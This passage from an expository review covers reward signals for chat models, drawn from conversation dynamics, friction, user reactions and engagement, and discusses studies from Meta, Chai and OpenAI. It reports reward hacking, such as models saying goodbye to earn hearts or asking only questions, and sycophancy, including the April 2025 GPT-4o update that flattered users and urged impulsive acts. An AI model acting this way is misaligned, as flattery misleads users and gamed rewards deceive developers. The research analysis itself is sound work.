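Vague requests therefore played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction (18.8% plus 42.0%). A reward that penalises the policy for every friction event would often penalise it for how the user wrote the prompt. Group normalisation removes some of this unfair penalty, since every rollout in a group starts from the same vague prompt. The remaining differences between rollouts come from how the policy handles the vagueness, which it can affect.

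Users' responses to friction also complicate penalising a model for corrections. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to recover. Friction ended productively in 76.8% of cases where the user corrected a factual error and 81.5% where the user challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording the request worked less well, ending unproductively in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when the user reworded it after removing an image. A reward that penalises corrections and rewordings equally loses useful information, because a correction often shows that a conversation is recovering, whereas a rewording more often shows that it is stuck.

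The labels are uncertain. For each question, the researchers compared their own answers on ten public conversations with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the questions until it reached 100% on the same ten conversations, so the final figure does not show how accurate the labels are on new ones. They could not check any labels against the Claude.ai data. The analysis also misses users who left the chat, so it probably undercounts the worst failures. The 49.7% is best read as a rough estimate under a broad definition.

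### Rewarding the shape of a conversation

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method intended to predict user satisfaction from the course of a conversation without having a model read the words. Crowdworkers held about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, averaging 8.7 turns each. After each conversation, they stated their goal and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

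Let U<sub>i</sub> be the embedding of the user's i-th message, M<sub>i</sub> that of the assistant's reply, T<sub>i</sub> that of the i-th turn by either speaker, and d the cosine distance between two embeddings. Three of the features are

$$\text{self-similarity}=\operatorname*{avg}_{i\neq j}\big(1-d(M_i,M_j)\big),\qquad \text{volatility}=\operatorname*{avg}_{i>1}d(T_i,T_{i-1}),\qquad \text{user shift}=\operatorname*{avg}_{i>1}d(U_i,U_{i-1})$$

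Self-similarity is high when the assistant repeats itself, for example by giving much the same apology after each failure. Volatility is high when the subject jumps from turn to turn. User shift (which the paper calls user self-consistency) is low when the user keeps to one line of enquiry. The trend in relevance is the slope of d(M<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>) over the conversation. If the distances between request and reply in four exchanges are 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, the slope is 0.02, and each reply is a little further from its request than the last. Other features measure distance from the user's stated goal.

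The remaining features are based on timing. They include how long each speaker takes, the median gap between turns, and the median absolute deviation of the gaps, which measures how irregular they are. For gaps of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40 seconds, the median is 5 seconds and the median absolute deviation is 1 second. Because a single long gap hardly affects either number, a coffee break won't distort them, but one very slow answer won't show up in them either.

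A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts a conversation's rating from the features. Gooding and Grefenstette tested it on 5,423 pairs of conversations with different ratings, measuring how often the predicted ratings put the two in the right order. Random guessing would get the order right 50% of the time. They held out each of 76 users in turn, so the model was always tested on someone whose conversations were not in its training data.

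| Information used | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Embedding distances and timings | 68.2% |
| Full transcript, graded from 1 to 5 by a language model | 70.0% |
| Both | 80.2% |

The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant. The combination is clearly better than either, and the separate models disagreed on 38.7% of pairs. The distances did better in creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5% for the transcript), while the transcript did better in accessibility support. Part of the combined model's advantage may come simply from breaking ties. The language model could give only whole numbers, so it probably tied on many pairs, and almost any additional signal would help to separate them. The goal features also depend on a written statement of the goal, which ordinary chat users don't supply.

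Certain combinations of features predicted low satisfaction better than single features did:

- **Mismatched effort.** The user keeps making much the same request while the replies become less relevant.
- **Broken promise.** The first reply is close to the request, but the conversation then becomes volatile. Satisfaction was highest when a poor start led to a stable conversation.
- **Slow and erratic.** Long gaps coincide with abrupt changes of subject near the end.
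- **Coherently wrong.** The conversation stays on topic while the replies become less relevant.

Mismatched effort had the largest effect, with a difference of 12.03 between the highest and lowest points of the fitted surface. That is larger than the rating scale, so it probably comes from extrapolating to combinations that few conversations contained. Satisfaction was highest when gaps between turns fell within a middle range, but that range depends on the assistant and the task.

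Some of the single-feature results also look odd. Gooding and Grefenstette write that satisfaction rises steadily with semantic cohesion, the similarity of the user's messages to the conversation so far, but their regression gives it a coefficient of −3.04. The regression gives distance from the user's goal a positive coefficient. These coefficients need to be checked on new data before a developer uses them as reward weights.

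Nobody trained a policy on the signal in this work. The experiment shows only that the features can rank finished conversations with an assistant that had not been optimised for those features. Optimisation could easily make the ranking unreliable. A policy could bring its replies closer to the requests by restating each question before answering it, and could lower its self-similarity by wording every apology differently, but neither change would help the user.

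### The case for some friction

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, object to dialogue systems that penalise every additional turn. They define positive friction as deliberately slowing the conversation for a longer-term benefit. The system might state an assumption, pause, repeat something for emphasis, give more detail than the user requested, or ask a question. Even trained annotators found these moves hard to label consistently, and the best agreement between any two was a kappa of about 0.42.

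The main experiment used MultiWOZ, a collection of tasks such as booking a hotel or restaurant in Cambridge. GPT-4o-mini played the customer, and the researchers added friction by describing it, with examples, in the assistant's prompt. A dialogue succeeded if the assistant found the right place and gave every detail the customer asked for.

| Friction in the assistant's prompt | Bookings that succeeded | Average turns |
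|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 4.8 |
| Stating assumptions | 59.0% | 4.5 |
| Asking questions | 59.9% | 4.6 |
| Giving extra detail | 61.9% | 4.7 |
| All three | 62.8% | 4.8 |

Success rose by 6.4 percentage points and the average number of turns did not change, even though 56% of the turns in the last row contained friction. A turn count would therefore not have distinguished the two assistants. Because the customer was simulated, the experiment provides little evidence of how much friction people will tolerate. The success measure also directly favours extra detail, since an assistant that volunteers more information is more likely to cover everything on the customer's list.

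Adding more friction sometimes made results worse. In a text-based game of household tasks, an agent that could ask questions succeeded 59.0% of the time and needed far fewer physical actions than one that could not talk to the user, which succeeded 51.5% of the time. With all three kinds of friction, the success rate fell to 46.1%. İnan and colleagues suspect that the agent used up its limited number of steps talking.

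In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 participants write short texts with six chatbots altered to add friction, with ordinary ChatGPT, and alone. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies half as long as the prompt. Another asked for the user's own draft answer before replying. A third hid its reply unless the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid it unless the user kept resetting a 15-second timer. The fifth gave its reply one sentence at a time, and the sixth replied only with questions.

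After each text, participants rated mental and physical demand, effort, frustration and performance on a standard workload questionnaire. All six altered chatbots increased effort and frustration compared with ChatGPT. Frustration rose most with the minimum prompt length (by 7.6 points) and the timer (7.5), and least with the request for a draft (2.3). ChatGPT users took 3.15 minutes on average, and the altered chatbots added as much as 3.4 minutes. Writing with any of the altered chatbots took longer on average than writing without help.

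In return, participants felt the text was more their own, and with most designs they remembered it better. On a recall test scored from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 after using ChatGPT, 0.78 after using the chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 after writing alone. Nobody measured whether the texts were better, so these benefits matter mainly to people who want to learn or write in their own voice.

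The same design could help one person and obstruct another. One participant found the questions useful for working out what to think, but they got in the way of another who had already chosen an argument and wanted evidence for it. Some participants also worked around the rules. One met the minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. Judging the design by prompt length alone would have made it look successful.

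### Telling useful friction from useless friction

Training a chatbot with a reward that penalises all friction also removes useful friction, because the conversation shows the friction but often not its benefit. Suppose the chatbot warns 100 people before giving them a command that deletes files, and one of them checks and finds the wrong folder selected. The log contains 100 interruptions but no record of the loss that person avoided. Training on this reward would remove the warning and encourage the model to agree with mistaken users, since disagreement risks an argument.

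Two later outcomes help to distinguish useful friction from other kinds. Useful friction should make the task more likely to succeed and reduce reversals, in which the user undoes or corrects something the assistant delivered.

Suppose a user pastes in a project plan and asks the assistant to move everything back two weeks. In one rollout, the assistant asks whether the client's deadline of 30 June should move too. The user says no, receives a plan with that date unchanged, and uses it. In a second rollout, the assistant moves every date without asking. The user thanks it, but returns an hour later to say that the client's deadline can't move, and the assistant corrects the plan.

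One rule deducts 0.2 for any friction visible by the user's next message. Another gives 1 point for a plan the user ends up keeping and deducts 0.3 for each reversal. Each advantage below is a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the two rollouts.

| Rule | Reward for asking | Reward for guessing | Advantage of asking | Advantage of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise immediate friction | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
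| Reward success, penalise reversals | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The immediate rule trains the policy to guess, whereas the outcome rule trains it to ask. If the user's first message had already said that the client's deadline was fixed, a rollout that needlessly asked about it and one that kept it fixed without asking would both score 1.0 under the outcome rule. A small penalty for the effort required of the user, like the one in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, would favour not asking.

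Developers can't estimate the value of an assistant's questions simply by comparing logged conversations with and without them. An assistant asks more questions when a request is vague, and vague requests fail more often anyway, so the questions can look harmful. A fairer comparison continues a conversation from the same point twice, once with the question and once without, as CollabLLM's simulations could do. Developers still need to check the result with real users, because simulated users rarely lose patience.

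Reversals can also become less frequent because users miss mistakes or because a confident reply persuades them not to check. Whenever possible, success should therefore be measured outside the conversation, for example by checking whether the code passes its tests or the restaurant has the booking.

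## Using clicks, reactions and continued use as reward

A chat product can record which answers users rate, which ones they ask the model to regenerate, whether they write back, and whether they return the next day. These records cost very little to collect, and they come from the people the model is meant to serve, whereas a reward model usually learns from paid annotators. But the records exist only for answers that somebody has already read, and training needs scores for new answers the model generates, which no user will see.

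### From a logged event to a score

A classifier fills the gap. The developer picks an event, such as a thumbs-up, and labels every logged answer with s = 1 if the event followed and s = 0 if it didn't. A language model with a single number as its output then learns to predict the label from the conversation x and the answer y, by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y))+(1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

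Here u(x, y) is the raw score, and σ, the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, turns it into a probability. If the classifier gives an answer a 20% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 1.61 if the user gives one and 0.22 if they don't. The formula uses single answers instead of pairs, which suits product logs because a user normally sees only one answer to each message.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether a user of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, will give an answer a heart. Users can add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, by holding a finger on the answer, but only about 0.1% of answers get one. A classifier that always predicted "no heart" would therefore be right about 99.9% of the time. To give the classifier more positive cases to learn from, the team raised the share of answers with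 hearts to 10% of its million training examples.

This inflates the predictions, because the odds of a heart are about 111 times higher in the training set than in the log. A predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a real one of about 0.9%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but a developer who adds the prediction to another reward has to allow for the inflation.

The developer can use the classifier's prediction directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. A milder use is rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each logged prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the ones the classifier scores highest. The mildest use leaves the chat model's weights unchanged, and the product generates several answers to each message and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

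### What the labels miss

Few users react, and those who do are not typical. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In a hypothetical example, companionship accounts for 10% of answers, and 0.8% of those get a heart, against 0.02% of all others. The overall rate would be about 0.1%, but 82% of the hearts would come from companionship, so the classifier would mostly learn what pleases people who want company.

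Answers without a reaction are even harder to interpret. An answer may have been wrong, or it may have been excellent but shown to a user who never leaves reactions. Users also rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart classifier sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried to filter out these examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped.

A classifier can also score well on its test without judging the answers. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio of positive to negative labels differs widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. Suppose users rate equal numbers of each and approve of 90% of the role-play answers and 50% of the images. A classifier that recognises only the kind of conversation would rank a random liked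 answer above a random disliked one 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Han and colleagues report 85% on this measure. Their test also mixed different conversations, so part of that figure may reflect the conversation rather than the answer.

Group normalisation cancels any bonus that depends only on the prompt. The reward then depends on the classifier's ability to tell apart several answers to the same prompt, which a developer should test separately.

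Retention, the share of users who still use the product after a given time, takes days or weeks to observe. Whether a user returns also depends on every answer they read and on many other things. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions.

Users can attach even an immediate reaction to the wrong message. Suppose a user asks for a tax estimate. The assistant asks about their income and then gives the right figure. The user says thanks, and the assistant wishes them a good night. If the user gives only that last message a thumbs-up, the log records 1 for the pleasantry and 0 for the two useful messages. Nie and colleagues saw that users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that came later, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the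 end of a conversation, where flattery is common, which the team compares to the sycophancy OpenAI reported in ChatGPT.

Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single answers can replace paired comparisons. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if annotators had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A classifier trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, so developers can manage without pairs. But every label in this test was about the answer it was attached to, so the test does not show what happens when a reaction is about an earlier turn.

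### Early experiments with users' behaviour

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues argued that asking people to press feedback buttons doesn't scale, and that a chatbot should learn from how people respond to it. Over several months, people talked to more than 40 small dialogue models on the team's website. The researchers then computed rewards from signals in the logs, including the sentiment of the user's replies, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, and laughter.

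Training used only logged exchanges, so it needed no classifier to predict reactions to new answers. The algorithm estimated the total future reward from each word choice, giving less weight to later rewards, so laughter several turns after a reply could still count in its favour.

A follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used about 46,000 user messages paired with replies. The reward included a bonus for asking questions, so a version trained only to maximise reward wrote nothing but questions. It also made every message as long as possible and produced nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" A KL penalty for diverging from the pre-trained model kept the language plausible.

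Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, applied the idea to Chai, a commercial app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers, and the user saw the one that a small predictor scored highest. The chatbot's weights didn't change.

The researchers compared two labels and their combination. Under the continuation label, an answer counted as good if the user kept writing after it. One version required two more messages, so in a conversation with six answers, the first four would count as good and the last two as bad, even if the user left satisfied. Under the no-retry label, an answer counted as good unless the user asked for a new version. The table compares each predictor with no predictor over 30 days, using a separate group of new users for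 each.

| Event the predictor was trained on | Conversation length | Retry rate | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three predictors, the one that lengthened conversations most had the lowest user retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Retries don't explain it either, because they fell by similar amounts in all three groups. Irvine and colleagues offer no reason for it, and their paper is a draft with "X%" in place of some results.

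They also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of answers. Users gave the top mark, four stars, 84% of the time. Using a predictor of four-star answers lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while using a predictor of answers with at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Because most ratings were already four stars, avoiding poor answers was more useful than looking for perfect ones.

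### Why a longer conversation can be a worse one

Users write another message when an answer interests them and also when it fails. Suppose 100 people ask each of two chatbots the same billing question. The first answers correctly, and 30 people go on to ask something else. The second answers incorrectly, and 60 people write back, 45 of them to object. A predictor trained on whether users continue would score the second chatbot higher. Users also stop writing for different reasons. The 70 people who left the first chatbot had what they needed, but some of the 40 who left the second had given up.

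The length of a conversation also depends on how fast the chatbot replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed the chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. A developer comparing two models by conversation length therefore has to run them at the same speed.

A long conversation is usually a bad sign for a help desk, though it may be what customers of a companion app want. In either case, a developer can measure continuation together with an event that suggests failure, as Chai did with retries, or check whether the user's next message is a correction.

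*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward for finishing a conversation with one for prolonging it. The researchers put a small talking robot beside the floor map of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, mainly to give directions. The robot had six speaking styles, each combining a slow, normal or fast pace with concise or detailed wording. Before each encounter, a program drew a plausible success rate for each style, based on that style's results so far, and used the style with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, uses successful styles more often but still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

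Each reward applied to about 480 encounters. Users entered their ratings on a tablet, and three of the researchers watched by video and voted on whether the other two events had occurred.

| Reward of 1 if | Styles used most (share of encounters) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user rated the robot at least 6 out of 7 | Normal and detailed (50%); normal and concise (20%) | 61%; 63% |
| The conversation closed with thanks or a farewell | Normal and concise (31%); fast and concise (24%) | 39%; 39% |
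| The robot and the user each spoke at least twice | Slow and concise (42%); fast and detailed (25%) | 60%; 60% |

Rating therefore favoured a normal pace, closure favoured short answers, and the two-turn reward favoured both slow speech and a rapid stream of detail, which have little in common. Song and colleagues guess that slow speech leaves people room to ask questions, while a rapid stream of detail gives them more to respond to.

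The ranking of the styles is also uncertain. Under the closure reward, slow detailed speech and fast detailed speech never succeeded, but the program tried them only nine and eight times, respectively. In a separate run that used all six styles about equally, 29% and 47% of encounters with these two styles reached a proper close. That run took place mostly on holidays, when the visitors were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a few early failures can make Thompson sampling neglect a good style. The study provides stronger evidence that the choice of event to reward changes what a system learns than that any particular style is best.

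### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay. They compared people's behaviour on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they used the chatbot that first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

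The link between giving hearts and coming back is weak support for using hearts as a reward, because people who already like the product may do both. The effect is also tiny for any realistic improvement. The strongest model in the experiment raised the share of answers with a heart from 0.100% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the estimated relation implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

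The classifier predicted hearts well. The team used it to score ten earlier chat models on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which real users gave hearts when they tried those models. None of the ten had been directly optimised for hearts.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The reward for each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Users were randomly assigned one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

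| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

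Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Percentages mean little for a Bradley–Terry score because its zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores can be interpreted. A gap of 0.25 points means that the helpfulness model gives the original version's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

The most visible side effect was that the model kept saying goodbye. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, the user greets the model partway through a conversation, and the model replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight says goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also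 asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A reward for continuing the conversation would have discouraged goodbyes, although hearts and continued conversation are both supposed to indicate a satisfied user.

Responses stayed about the same length but became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style. They limited the damage by trying several weights and favouring the middle one. They also suggest counting hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which should allow the model to say goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

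### Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues were more cautious with reactions. Their report covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The versions date from March 2024 to March 2025, and the last eight came after the public launch in July 2024. All derive from Llama 3.1 70B. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the product.

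The team trained a predictor for each of five user actions: writing again within 10 minutes, adding a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and leaving written feedback. The team took written feedback as a sign that the answer needed improvement.

The main reward still came from annotators, who read a character's description and the conversation so far and chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues explain that user data stayed noisy after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality and make-up of the annotators' comparisons. For example, they filtered pairs by differences in length or number of emojis so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score replies on those features.

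Annotators' labels were noisy too. In one experiment, three people judged each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. When the test used one of the three labels at random, accuracy stayed at 59% to 60%, with or without training. But the team could ask three annotators the same question and see where they disagreed, which a log of single reactions doesn't allow.

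The team kept only two of the five predictors, those for continuing and thumbs-up, because they were the most consistent. In a small study, both correlated strongly with the annotators' reward model and gave similar results when comparing versions of the chatbot. This agreement suggests that they are reliable, but it also means they add little to what the annotators have already supplied.

Nie and colleagues used neither predictor as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Early in the report they describe such predictors as auxiliary rewards, but in their analysis they call the predictors unsuitable for direct optimisation. Their reasons include the late reactions, the cluster of thumbs-ups at the end and the ratios that varied between kinds of conversation. They also found that the predictors tended to score the user's earlier mood instead of the latest reply. The failure of version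 12, which overfitted the annotators' reward model, made them even more cautious.

They used the two predictors in rejection sampling instead, as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. This limits the harm a faulty predictor can do, because it only ranks a few replies that existing models produce. In reinforcement learning, the policy can keep shifting towards replies that the predictor scores too highly.

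### Breadth, depth and the cost in other skills

To judge each version, the team measured engagement in two ways. Let Y<sub>i,d</sub> be 1 if user i engaged with the product in period d of the test and 0 otherwise, let D be the set of periods, and let S<sub>i</sub> be the user's total activity, such as messages sent. For a group of n users,

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}Y_{i,d},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[S_i>0]}$$

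Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average activity of users who were active at all.

Suppose that, of four users tracked over seven days, one is active every day and sends 60 messages, one is active on two days and sends 10, and two never appear. Breadth, the share of possible user-days with activity, is 9/28, or 32%, and depth, the number of messages per active user, is 35. If a new model attracts a third person for one day and two messages, breadth rises to 36% but depth falls to 24. If the person who sent 10 messages leaves because of the new model instead, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 60. Depth can therefore improve because casual users leave, so a developer has to read the two numbers together.

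For each test, the team randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days. The table shows the percentage change in each measure, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (±1.3) | +3.5 (±4.4) |
| 9 | +1.7 (±1.0) | +1.4 (±4.5) |
| 10 | +2.1 (±1.2) | +3.8 (±3.5) |
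| 11 | +4.5 (±1.0) | +18.2 (±2.5) |
| 12 | +0.1 (±0.4) | −2.9 (±2.7) |
| 13 | +2.1 (±0.6) | +19.4 (±2.3) |
| 14 | +8.8 (±2.4) | +11.2 (±3.9) |
| 15 | +0.4 (±0.5) | +5.0 (±1.0) |

The headline gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth come from different versions. Nie and colleagues also write that seven of the eight versions improved. That is true of each measure separately, but only six improved on both, and only four did so by more than the margin of error.

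Along with better conversation, images and more recent training prompts contributed to the gains. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, equal to that version's entire gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which the team calls the main cause of that version's gain. Reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than learning on prompts from older versions.

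Seven days is too short to show whether people stayed after the novelty wore off. Neither measure shows whether the time they spent left them better off.

Training for social chat also made the model worse at other skills. Version 7, the last before launch, scored below the original Llama model on all eight standard tests in the report's comparison. The table shows six of these tests, with later scores for version 14.

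| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

The general knowledge score recovered fully and the mathematics score recovered partly, but the score for short programs kept falling. The team had mixed Llama's original training data into the early stages to protect these skills. The comparison can't separate the effects of the engagement reward and fine-tuning on social conversations, because Nie and colleagues report no version with the same fine-tuning but without the reward.

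## What happens when user approval is rewarded

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers often trace it to training on human approval, by an argument with four steps:

1. People rate an answer when they read it, usually before they can tell whether it was right or whether the advice worked.
2. Some people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them.
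3. A reward fitted to these ratings scores agreement higher than it deserves.
4. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy agree more often, even with users who are wrong.

How chat products collect ratings determines when users give them. The rest of the argument needs evidence. There is good evidence about what people prefer, but the evidence about the effect of training is mixed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

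On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

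The first public account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update added a reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

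Adding a reward for user approval can change which reply scores highest, even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a weak business idea. With invented numbers, a cautious reply scores 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while an enthusiastic reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and thumbs-ups 0.3, the cautious reply has the higher total, 0.61 to 0.59. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the enthusiastic reply does, 0.62 to 0.58. OpenAI has not given its actual weights in either account.

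OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare them with the rest, people seemed to like it. But the A/B tests counted thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

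The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

The episode fits the four-step argument, but it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports a version of the update trained without that signal.

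### What raters prefer

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a regression predicted which answer the annotator had chosen:

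$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1, 0 or −1 depending on which answer, if either, has more of feature i, and α<sub>i</sub> is the feature's effect. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although its rank depended on the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

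Optimisation can enlarge even a six-point effect. In a Bradley–Terry model, raising a probability from 50% to 56% takes a score difference of about 0.24. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, an answer that agrees with the user can then become about 11 times as likely as an equally good one that doesn't. At β = 1, it becomes only 1.3 times as likely. A correction can still score higher if the reward for its accuracy exceeds 0.24.

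Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated how far each answer agreed with it, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one, and how often it agreed less. The last two columns give the difference between those two shares for particular kinds of claim.

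| Preference data | Preferred answer agrees more | Agrees less | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement in Anthropic-HH is therefore less worrying than its size suggests. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, has a large gap in the cases where agreement does harm. Community Alignment, whose annotators were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, has almost no overall gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the datasets differ in their examples and instructions as well as their raters, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. The comparison does rule out a uniform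 human taste for flattery as the explanation.

### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. Across 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher in 45% of cases.

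Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up, which made the task harder, but they had not held the mistaken beliefs themselves, so real users might choose the correction less often. The comparison also favoured the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. It shows that a well-crafted sycophantic answer can score highly, but does not show that ordinary answers do so this often.

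### Whether training amplifies it

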